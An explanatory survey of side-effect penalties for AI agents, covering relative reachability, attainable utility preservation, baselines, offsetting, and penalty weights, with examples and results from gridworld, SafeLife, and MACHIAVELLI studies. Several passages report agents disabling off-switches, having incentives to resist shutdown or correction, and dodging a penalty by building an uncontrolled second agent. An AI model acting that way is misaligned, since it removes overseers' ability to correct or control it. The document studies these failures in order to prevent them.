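A robot with an ordinary reward put everything into the nearer cupboard. A person looking for the dishes lost 7 points, 1 for each step, and a person who would check only one cupboard never found them. A robot that considered the person but assumed that people can see everything put it all into the other cupboard, and someone looking for utensils lost 1 point. The robot that accounted for the person's limited view lost 4 points by putting each item back where the person expected it, and the person lost nothing.

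In another test, the other two robots knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. The robot with the new reward went around the sign. It also closed a cupboard that held expired food. If the cupboard had stayed open, the person would have seen the food, eaten it and become ill.

The robot in these tests weighted the person's reward about four times as heavily as its own, and the researchers wrote the person's possible routines by hand. Leaving the kitchen as it was would also have prevented all of these harms, so a robot that minimised changed fluents would probably have done well. When the robot can't put things back, it needs to consider people's beliefs separately. In the errand, someone who last saw the mug on the table will look for it there. The goal requires the mug to move, so all three plans leave that person with a false belief, and the robot would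 have to tell them or leave a note.

The method gives a robot no reason to correct a false belief unless the belief lowers the person's reward. Some designers may want to penalise false beliefs even when they don't lower reward, which requires an explicit model of what people believe. Klassen and colleagues point out that such a penalty would need exceptions for cases like parents telling their children about the tooth fairy or guests keeping quiet about a surprise party. In standard logical models of belief, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but real people miss inferences and forget things. The paper suggests asking a language model what a person would believe in a given situation, but leaves this for future work.

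## Penalising lost options: what to measure

Before an agent can minimise the goals or routines it blocks, someone has to write down what other people may want to do. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to do without that list by having the agent track its own options. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer fill it with flowers or move it to another room, so one collision removes many options. A penalty for lost options may therefore protect the vase even if nobody mentioned it.

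Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a general form. After each action, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the agent's current state, and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d measures how much s differs from b, and the penalty weight β sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of deviation. Unlike a ban, a penalty lets the agent break eggs if the reward for an omelette is large enough, while a few saved steps would not justify breaking a vase.

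The baseline might be the starting state or the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. In the mug errand these are the same, because nothing changes unless the robot acts. Without the battery, the errand has three true-or-false variables (mug, vase and door), so it has 8 states. The robot can undo any change except breaking the vase.

### Distance from the baseline

The most obvious deviation measure adds up how far each variable is from its baseline value:

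d(s; b) = Σ |sᵢ − bᵢ|

With the mug included, this measure gives 2 for plans A and B and 1 for plan C. A broken vase adds no more to the total than an open door, as with the count of changed fluents. The measure also doesn't account for what the agent can do next. A box pushed one square across the floor and a box wedged in a corner may be equally far from where they started, but the agent can move only the first one back.

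Choosing better variables helps only if the designer knows which ones matter. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, describes a proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. It also discusses an AI that discovers it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be a trivial change in comparison.

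### Whether the agent can go back

An alternative is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The factor γ is at most 1. If it is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y, and if it is lower, a longer journey also lowers R. The unreachability measure is

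d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

With γ = 1, plan A gets a penalty of 1 and the other two plans get 0, so the measure distinguishes the vase from the door without anyone listing either. Lowering γ to 0.9 also gives the robot a reason to close the door. If changing any one variable takes one step, the starting state is two steps away after plan B and one step away after plan C, so their penalties are 0.19 and 0.1.

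The score can't go above 1, which is a problem when every plan does something irreversible. Suppose the mug comes in a sealed box that the robot has to tear open. No plan can then restore the starting state, so all three score 1 and the robot again chooses the shortest, plan A. Similarly, a robot that has to break one egg gets no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen. Including the battery would have the same effect if the robot had no charger, because it could never get back to 100 points.

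### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent might want to reach, instead of just the baseline. Their relative reachability measure is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x, the agent compares how easily it could reach x from the baseline with how easily it can reach x now. The penalty includes only losses in reachability.

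From the start of the errand, the robot can reach all 8 states. After plan A it can no longer reach the 4 in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After plans B and C it can still reach all 8, so the penalty is 0. If each step reduces the reward by 1 and the penalty applies once, at the end, plan B beats plan A whenever β is above 4. Plan C never beats plan B, because without discounting the robot gains nothing by closing a door that it could close later.

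Discounting doesn't change that here, although it did for unreachability. With γ = 0.9 and one step per change, plan A scores 0.451, and plans B and C both score 0.045. The open door puts the closed-door states a step further away but the open-door states a step closer, which offsets some of the distance added by moving the mug. To get the door closed, the designer could give the closed-door states more weight in the average. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weights of this kind, which a system could learn from human feedback.

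The relative reachability penalty increases with the amount of damage, but each further irreversible change adds less to it. Each irreversible change to a true-or-false variable halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25, and the tenth about 0.001. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has already broken nine vases almost no reason to avoid breaking another.

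The halving also applies to things that don't matter. Suppose the model records whether the dust on the windowsill is undisturbed, and the draught from the open door scatters it permanently. The model now has 16 states. Plan A loses the 8 with an intact vase, while plans B and C lose the 8 with undisturbed dust. All three score 0.5, so the robot breaks the vase to save steps.

### Attainable utility

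Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the set of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are rewards for things the agent has not been asked to do. The attainable utility of such a reward is the highest total the agent could collect if it pursued that reward from now on. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

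Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of the i-th auxiliary reward if the agent takes action a first, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is roughly the special case that has one auxiliary reward for each state and counts only losses.

Suppose the errand has two auxiliary goals, an intact vase and an open door. A goal's value is 0.9ⁿ if the robot can achieve it in n steps and 0 if it can't. The values start at 1 for the vase and 0.9 for the door. Plan A changes them to 0 and 0.9, plan B changes them to 1 and 1, and plan C leaves them as they were. Without the scaling, the average absolute change is 0.5 for plan A, 0.05 for plan B and 0 for plan C. This gives the robot a small reason to close the door, even though leaving it open makes one of the goals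 easier.

The table compares the measures, with γ = 1 for the two based on reachability. The last column shows what happens if the robot must also tear open a sealed box.

| Measure | Plans A, B, C | Plans A, B, C with a torn box |
|---|---|---|
| State distance | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Unreachability | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, two goals | 0.5, 0.05, 0 | 0.5, 0.05, 0 |

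Penalising an agent for becoming more capable, as well as for losing options, discourages it from disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that expects its designers to switch it off so that they can correct its reward. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases nearly all of its attainable utilities. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also gives the agent less reason to make improvements that people would want.

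The auxiliary rewards can be chosen without considering the vase. Suppose each reward assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and its value is the highest number among the states the robot can still reach. Half the time, the best of the 8 states has an intact vase, so breaking the vase lowers that reward's value. With five random rewards, the chance that breaking the vase lowers none of their values is therefore only 1/32.

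Both measures concern what the agent itself can do, which may differ from what people can do, as it did with the tall robot that put the salt on a high shelf. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get round a penalty on gaining abilities by building a second agent that it doesn't control, since the second agent's abilities don't count as its own. A penalty on losing abilities doesn't have this weakness.

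### Rewarding possible future tasks

These measures seem sensible, but why should the number of reachable states matter to anyone? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, it wouldn't matter whether the vase was broken. They give the agent a bonus for how well it could do an unknown next task:

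β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the average, over chance events, of γ raised to the number of steps that task would take from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, where 1 − γ is treated as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. The designer doesn't know the next task, so F gives every possible state the same probability of being its goal. If the only possible next task were to restore the starting state, the bonus would reward the agent for being able to go back.

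On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, because eating the food makes every future task involving it impossible. So Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs n steps for a future task and the idle one needs m, the real agent receives the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, so it gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible if it had done nothing.

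When actions have predictable results, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. In the errand with γ = 1, the sum is 0.5 after plan A and 1 after either plan B or plan C, a difference equal to the earlier penalty of 0.5. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said she found it reassuring that starting from future tasks had led back to something so similar. She described her earlier formula, which had come from intuition, as a bit ad hoc.

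### Tests in gridworlds

Most of the evidence comes from gridworlds, simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares on a small board. In one, called Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the exact starting state after taking either route.

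In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error for 10,000 rounds. With the unreachability penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner under every baseline, as it did with no penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it learned the safer route. The researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that did best on a score the agent couldn't see. This is a fair way to test what a measure can achieve, but a designer who had such a score would have little need for the penalty.

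Turner and colleagues compared variants of their method in five gridworlds, including Box, which they call Options. In the other four, the agent could bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests. An agent with no penalty failed Box and the tests with the person and the off-switch, while relative reachability failed those with the off-switch and the rescued vase.

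This doesn't show that auxiliary rewards are better to measure than states, because the relative reachability agent also used a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their choices on both points. More surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards were random, and five were enough, though the standard setting used 30. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that different goals depend on many of the same things, so protecting a few random goals tends to protect the one people have in mind.

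For the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues built a harder puzzle, in which an agent collects coins with boxes in its way. A coin disappears when the agent picks it up, so the task itself can't be undone. The table shows the average number of side effects per round.

| Bonus | Vase | Box | 2 boxes, 2 coins | 3 boxes, 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
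| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return worked only where the agent could finish without taking an irreversible action. Once the agent had picked up a coin, it could no longer earn that bonus, so it pushed every box against a wall to save time. The exact future-task method left all the boxes movable, but it could not handle a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the values from a sample of possible tasks could handle the larger puzzle, though it caused about one side effect per round.

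### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a harder test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for a task, such as creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the agent can ruin one just by walking up to it. The earlier gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each, while SafeLife has billions of states and many ways to do damage.

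With that many states, an agent couldn't realistically learn the value of a reward that assigns an unrelated random number to each. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task, with a penalty for changing that amount, without being told about the green cells.

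The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. The table compares the method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and the last column describes an agent penalised for plain distance from the starting state.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty | Plain distance penalty |
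|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The plain distance penalty protected the green cells well in the first three tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts. The fourth world keeps changing on its own, so the agent with this penalty moved erratically and was penalised for cells it had never touched. The auxiliary reward worked in both kinds of world, though its benefit varied a lot. In a further experiment with new levels of the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%.

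The way the reward was generated also mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects fell by 48% in the fourth task but little or not at all in the others. So one arbitrary reward was enough to help, provided it captured some of the structure of the world. Adding more rewards didn't bring the improvement expected from the gridworld results. The researchers suspect that ruining a pattern lowers the value of many different rewards, which would explain why one could stand in for the rest.

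These tests used the levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to be more common when every round used a new level, but even the method's worst setting caused fewer than using no penalty. The penalty applies to what the agent eventually learns, so it can't prevent serious accidents during training.

### Larger and less visible worlds

In the 2021 interview, Krakovna called SafeLife the most complex environment in which anyone had tested such measures. She wanted to see them tested in environments more like a real room, including ones the agent could see only in part. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that these measures are limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Since nobody can observe everything in an open-ended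 environment, Osogami proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own, which they can always observe.

The criticism is hard to dispute for exact relative reachability, which compares every pair of states. The errand has 64 pairs, but adding nine vases would give 4,096 states and almost 17 million pairs. Attainable utility is less demanding because the agent only has to estimate values for a few rewards, which made the SafeLife experiments possible. But these estimates don't help with a vase the robot hasn't seen.

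Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language models. They note that the original method requires the designer to compute the best attainable value of every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to set the penalty weight, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. In their version, other models score each possible action, and the penalty is

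Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from the i-th model and a₀ is a cautious default action. The scores can come from anything that produces a number, so the system doesn't need a complete description of the state. It also adjusts the penalty weight after each step, to keep the rate of harm near a target.

The test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how well each available action served the game's objectives. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

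| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could avoid about 40% of the violations without losing reward, and only the stricter targets reduced its reward substantially. In a second test, on software repairs, the rate of harmful changes also stayed close to the target. This is good evidence that the form of the penalty works for agents that read text. It is much weaker evidence for the original idea, because the five scores describe ethical concerns that the researchers chose, and the experiment did not rely on random goals to protect anything.

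### When the agent learns the real goal later

An agent should keep options open that its owner may never use, because it may not know in advance which ones the owner will need. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a game in which a person has a goal and the agent at first knows only how likely each possible goal is. At a random moment the person reveals the real goal, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. Restaurant staff are in a similar position before the first customer orders, so they prepare for a range of dishes.

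Suppose the person has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that, until then, the best policy is the one that earns the most from the reward

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V(s)]

R̄(s) is the reward for being in state s, averaged over all the goals the person might have. E[V(s)] is the average of what the agent could achieve from s once it knew the goal. As p goes from near 0 to near 1, the agent should shift from mostly following its best guess about what people want to mostly keeping its options open. The theorem thus gives a reason for the general form of these penalties, with the weight depending on how soon a correction is likely. This reason for preserving options applies only if a correction might eventually come.

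The proof assumes that the person reveals the whole goal at once and that the agent can't influence when this happens, though a real agent might. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people may keep its own options open by preventing them from correcting it. Someone also has to say how likely each goal is, which is hard if they didn't know what to specify in the first place. The formula that Turner and colleagues derived from the theorem resembles attainable utility preservation but is not identical to it.

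The researchers checked whether the method scores well in this game. In two of the gridworlds, they let an agent act for ten steps and then gave it one of 1,000 random goals. In the Box world, the agent with the penalty did better than an ordinary one for 78% of the goals. In the world with the person in the way, it did better for only 49%, which is no better than chance, and the researchers were unsure why. Its average advantage there was still slightly positive because its wins tended to be larger than its losses.

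The penalised agent was far ahead in both worlds on the goal the designers had in mind, which was to reach the target square without the side effect. It was only slightly behind on the exact opposite of that goal. An owner who had got the goal completely backwards could therefore still have corrected this agent without much loss.

### Whether a measure can do without human values

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that these measures can't avoid the question of what people value, although much of their appeal is that they seem to. In its example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in its way. The robot's quickest option is to kick the bucket over into the pool, whose water has a slightly different balance of salts.

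If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can undo the loss by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing the loss takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's late husband took, it can't be replaced. The robot's action is the same in all three cases. Armstrong thinks always avoiding the bucket would not solve the problem, because nearly everything an agent does is irreversible in some respect, and a robot that avoided every irreversible change could do nothing.

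A discounted measure can handle part of this without any information about people. Ordinary water is quicker to replace than a special mixture, so losing the mixture brings a larger penalty, provided the model tracks salt. The bath water is harder to protect because its value lies in its history, and a model that describes only the water's current state would treat a perfect copy as the same thing. Tracking every molecule would protect the bath water, but it would also penalise disturbing any puddle.

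Krakovna largely accepts the objection. She said in the interview that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, but that it doesn't have to be. People's preferences can shape the weights on different options or the variables that describe the world. She would like that description to be as coarse as possible while capturing every difference people care about. In the errand, it would include the vase but not the dust, unless the room is a crime scene, where dust could be evidence. She hopes a household robot would pick up suitable concepts, such as separate objects and their colours, simply by learning to do what people ask.

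If the designer has to learn about human preferences anyway, learning all of them and leaving out the penalty might be simpler. Krakovna was not certain that the penalty is easier, but she thought a separate term for low impact might make it clearer to people what the agent is trying to avoid. Armstrong thinks a measure needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small change. For example, the owner of the vase and a visitor who finds it ugly would both expect it to be there after the robot has gone.

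## Setting the comparison and the weight of the penalty

After choosing a deviation measure, the designer must still choose the penalty's baseline and its weight β. The baseline could be the starting state or the state that would have occurred without the robot. The two have been the same so far in the mug errand, but they soon differ in an office where people come and go.

### Three baselines

Most methods use one of three baselines:

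- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, given everything it did before.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world suited people when the agent began. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make it suit them. One who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does.

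### Interference

Suppose the robot has carried out plan C, and the owner then opens the door to let in some air. Deviation is the number of variables, excluding the battery, that differ from the starting state. The mug and the door have changed, so the deviation is 2. Shutting the door lowers it to 1. As long as the penalty for a unit of deviation is larger than the penalty for a step, the robot shuts the door its owner has just opened.

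This is called interference. The inaction baseline avoids it, because the owner would have opened the door anyway. Leaving the door open then adds nothing to the penalty, and shutting it adds 1.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and taking the dish off the belt neither helps nor delays it. With the starting-state baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish, because many states become unreachable once the customer eats it. They left it alone with the other two baselines. Agents that used the simpler unreachability measure left the dish alone even with the starting-state baseline, but only because their penalty was at the maximum whatever they did.

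The bonus for future tasks has the same weakness if it leaves out the imaginary idle agent. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe that agent as following a baseline policy, a default course of action. Under their formal definition, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere if any policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the bonus.

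"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" proves that when actions have predictable results, no policy earns more reward for future tasks than the baseline policy of doing nothing. This is because, for each future task, the agent receives the smaller of its own value and the idle agent's. In the sushi restaurant test, the agent took the dish in every round without the baseline policy and never with it. For the neural-network version, adding the baseline policy cut the average number of times the agent took the dish from 0.64 per round to 0.05.

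The proof does not extend to chance events, because the formula treats the two agents' luck as independent. Suppose a colleague eats the last slice of cake on one day in five, and γ is 1. If the robot leaves the cake alone, the chance that both it and the idle agent still have cake is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the robot hides the cake, the chance is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the robot earns a larger bonus by hiding it. Comparing the two agents on the same day would remove this incentive, but the robot would have to know what the colleague would do.

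### Offsetting

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. With most of the measures, agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back.

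Undiscounted relative reachability was an exception when it counted only losses. Moving the vase is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to remove. But a measure that ignores reversible changes also gives a robot no reason to close a door.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalised for rescuing the vase only once, when it receives the reward. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so standing still incurs no penalty and putting the vase back would incur a new one. In the gridworlds where their full method passed every test, they also tried it with the other two baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped the pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back. The agents differed only in their baseline, so the baseline clearly caused the difference in behaviour.

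### Effects that arrive later

With the simplest stepwise baseline, the penalty misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing then, so the baseline also contains a broken vase.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from now on, once from its present state and once from the baseline state, and compares the two predictions. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an off-switch takes effect after two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. Before scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 if the agent compares only the next step. With a rollout, the agent compares staying on with being off, and the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the value of γ they used.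 At its normal setting, an agent without rollouts disabled the switch.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Victoria Krakovna posted on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), uses two examples to show that rollouts still leave a problem. In the first, an agent must open the front door to go shopping. The published future-task paper adds a wind that will knock over a vase if the door stays open. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent incurs the penalty. One step later, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

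In the second example, a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably add another penalty. The inaction baseline compares the collision with a world where the car never set off, so it gives the agent a reason to brake.

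The table shows what each baseline encourages, using a measure that counts changed variables.

| Baseline | Door the owner opened | Vase the agent rescued | Door the agent opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | shuts it | leaves it safe | closes it |
| Inaction | leaves it open | puts it back on the belt | closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves it open | leaves it safe | leaves it open |

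In the errand, the stepwise baseline makes plan C look worse than plan B, because plan C incurs one penalty for opening the door and another for closing it.

### Which effects the agent should undo

Krakovna argues that this is a trade-off that better predictions won't remove. The stepwise baseline takes the agent's earlier actions as given, so the agent has no reason to undo either a rescue or a danger it has created. The two differ in their role in the task. Saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop.

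Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect what the task achieved. The designer gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the vase is off the belt, rather than a single reward for the rescue. If the agent receives a penalty of β · d per step for the intact vase, it will leave the vase safe as long as β · d is less than 1. Krakovna thinks this is reasonable to ask of the designer, since a reward ought to describe what an agent should achieve, even though it can't list everything the agent should not do.

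If such a reward isn't feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline would be a world with the vase already off the belt. The method requires a reward that comes only for real achievements, not for small signs of progress.

In reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong took the examples as evidence that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. Adam Shimi asked whether the baseline should also reflect what ought to happen, since the default outcome is sometimes good and sometimes bad, as when a pedestrian is killed. Krakovna answered that the baseline only filters out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what ought to happen would usually require human input for each environment, which these methods are meant to avoid.

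Shimi also suggested comparing each outcome with the current state. Alexander Turner, who had proposed the stepwise baseline, liked the idea but thought it would give agents a strong reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on now and could stay on would count being switched off as a large change.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to Krakovna's solution. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Second, many tasks have no final state, and the agent earns rewards along the way. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

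One proposal is to use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal, such as a vase staying intact, and could undo the rest. The proposal does not specify how this would work for tasks without a goal state.

Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. This gives it a reason to close a door it just opened, but not to reverse something it did last year, which people may since have relied on. It could still rescue a vase and put it back where it would break within the same period.

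The inaction baseline seems the best of the three baselines for a short job like the errand. The goal condition applies to the final state, so the robot can't collect its reward and then carry the mug back to the table. The objections matter more for agents that run for months.

### What counts as doing nothing

Two of the baselines depend on what would happen if the agent did nothing, and for some machines "doing nothing" is hard to define. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give inaction the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, which they note would cause a car on a winding road to crash. With the stepwise baseline, an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. The inaction baseline can have the same problem because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over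 from a human driver when the car is already moving.

A robot carrying a tray of glasses has a similar problem. If inaction means cutting the power, and the gripper opens when the power goes off, the baseline is broken glass, so throwing the tray on the floor adds no penalty. Defining inaction as holding still makes the baseline a full tray, and the robot then receives the full penalty for dropping it. A moving car has no equally simple alternative. Following the road would be a better default than releasing the controls, but that default is hard to define without referring to the task.

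Rollouts have the same difficulty. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. If the prediction assumes that the agent does nothing after jumping, the agent can't prepare to land, so the jump looks more harmful than it is. They propose predicting what the agent would do under its current policy instead.

Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent safe behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues disagree in their 2020 paper. They think it should represent what happens by default, however bad that is, because the agent didn't cause it. The second view works for a robot that fetches mugs, since the office can function without it. It works less well for a self-driving car, because once someone has handed over the controls, the agent is surely responsible for a crash that results from doing nothing.

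Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody turned the AI on. To make this possibility real, they imagine sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Even this is complicated, because people who found that the AI hadn't started would probably try again.

They also compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories, because small differences can grow. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, serving apricots instead of biscuits might decide a very close election. They would not count this as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. In such a world, an agent that compared single histories would be penalized for almost anything it did, and might therefore do nothing.

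### When the weight changes the plan

Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the mug and loses 0.1 per step, and the relative reachability penalty (0.5 for plan A, 0 for the others) applies once, at the end. The totals are:

- Plan A: 0.6 − 0.5β
- Plan B: 0.4
- Plan C: 0.3

The robot switches from plan A to plan B when the weight exceeds 0.4. As before, no weight makes it choose plan C. The threshold depends on the scale of the reward. It was 4 when each step subtracted 1 from the reward, so a weight that works can fail if someone rescales the reward.

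In this case a designer can choose a very large weight, since doing nothing earns 0 and plan B always earns 0.4. This fails when every way of delivering the mug incurs a penalty. The table shows the behaviour each weight produces, ignoring exact ties.

| Measure and task | Breaks the vase | Delivers the mug and spares the vase | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | below 0.4 | above 0.4 | never |
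| Relative reachability, mug in a sealed box | below 0.8 | never | above 0.8 |
| Changed variables | below 0.3 | never | above 0.3 |
| Changed variables, delivery worth 2 | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.3 | above 1.3 |
| Changed variables, mug not counted | below 0.3 | above 0.3 | never |

In the second and third rows, the robot goes straight from breaking the vase to doing nothing, although it could deliver the mug safely. A larger reward for delivery can make plan C the best choice, as the fourth row shows. But a larger reward can also outweigh the penalty for more damage if a destructive plan earns more than a careful one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap the task reward, so that the agent can't offset the penalty for a huge impact with a huge reward.

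The last row leaves the mug's own move out of the penalty. Doing nothing then has no advantage over plan C, and any weight above 0.3 works. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly recommend that, for an AI that gives advice, the penalty exempt the content of its message. They warn that the message could still be dangerous, because nothing then limits its effects. Exempting a mug's position is much less risky.

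Adjusting the weight also can't correct a measure that treats harmful and harmless changes alike. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another a larger amount of harmless waste. With a high weight, the controller shuts the plant down, and with a lower one, it still favours the toxic reaction.

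### Starting with a high weight

Designers can't usually calculate these thresholds. One precaution is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. After their gridworld tests, Turner and colleagues thought this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. In those tests, the agent began to stay idle at a weight of 1. Reaching the goal ended the round and cut off every auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty for reaching it was exactly 1. With any weight above 1, the weighted penalty exceeded the reward of 1. Their standard weight was 0.67.

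Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the method is safe in general. Someone might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction could skip the useful range and reach the dangerous one. In the fourth row of the table, going from 1.5 to 0.2 in one step would miss the safe range. Smaller steps would help there, but not in the second and third rows, which have no safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein think a powerful AI could also have no safe range. If people knew it had done anything at all, that knowledge might affect economic policy or later AI research, so every useful action would have a large impact.

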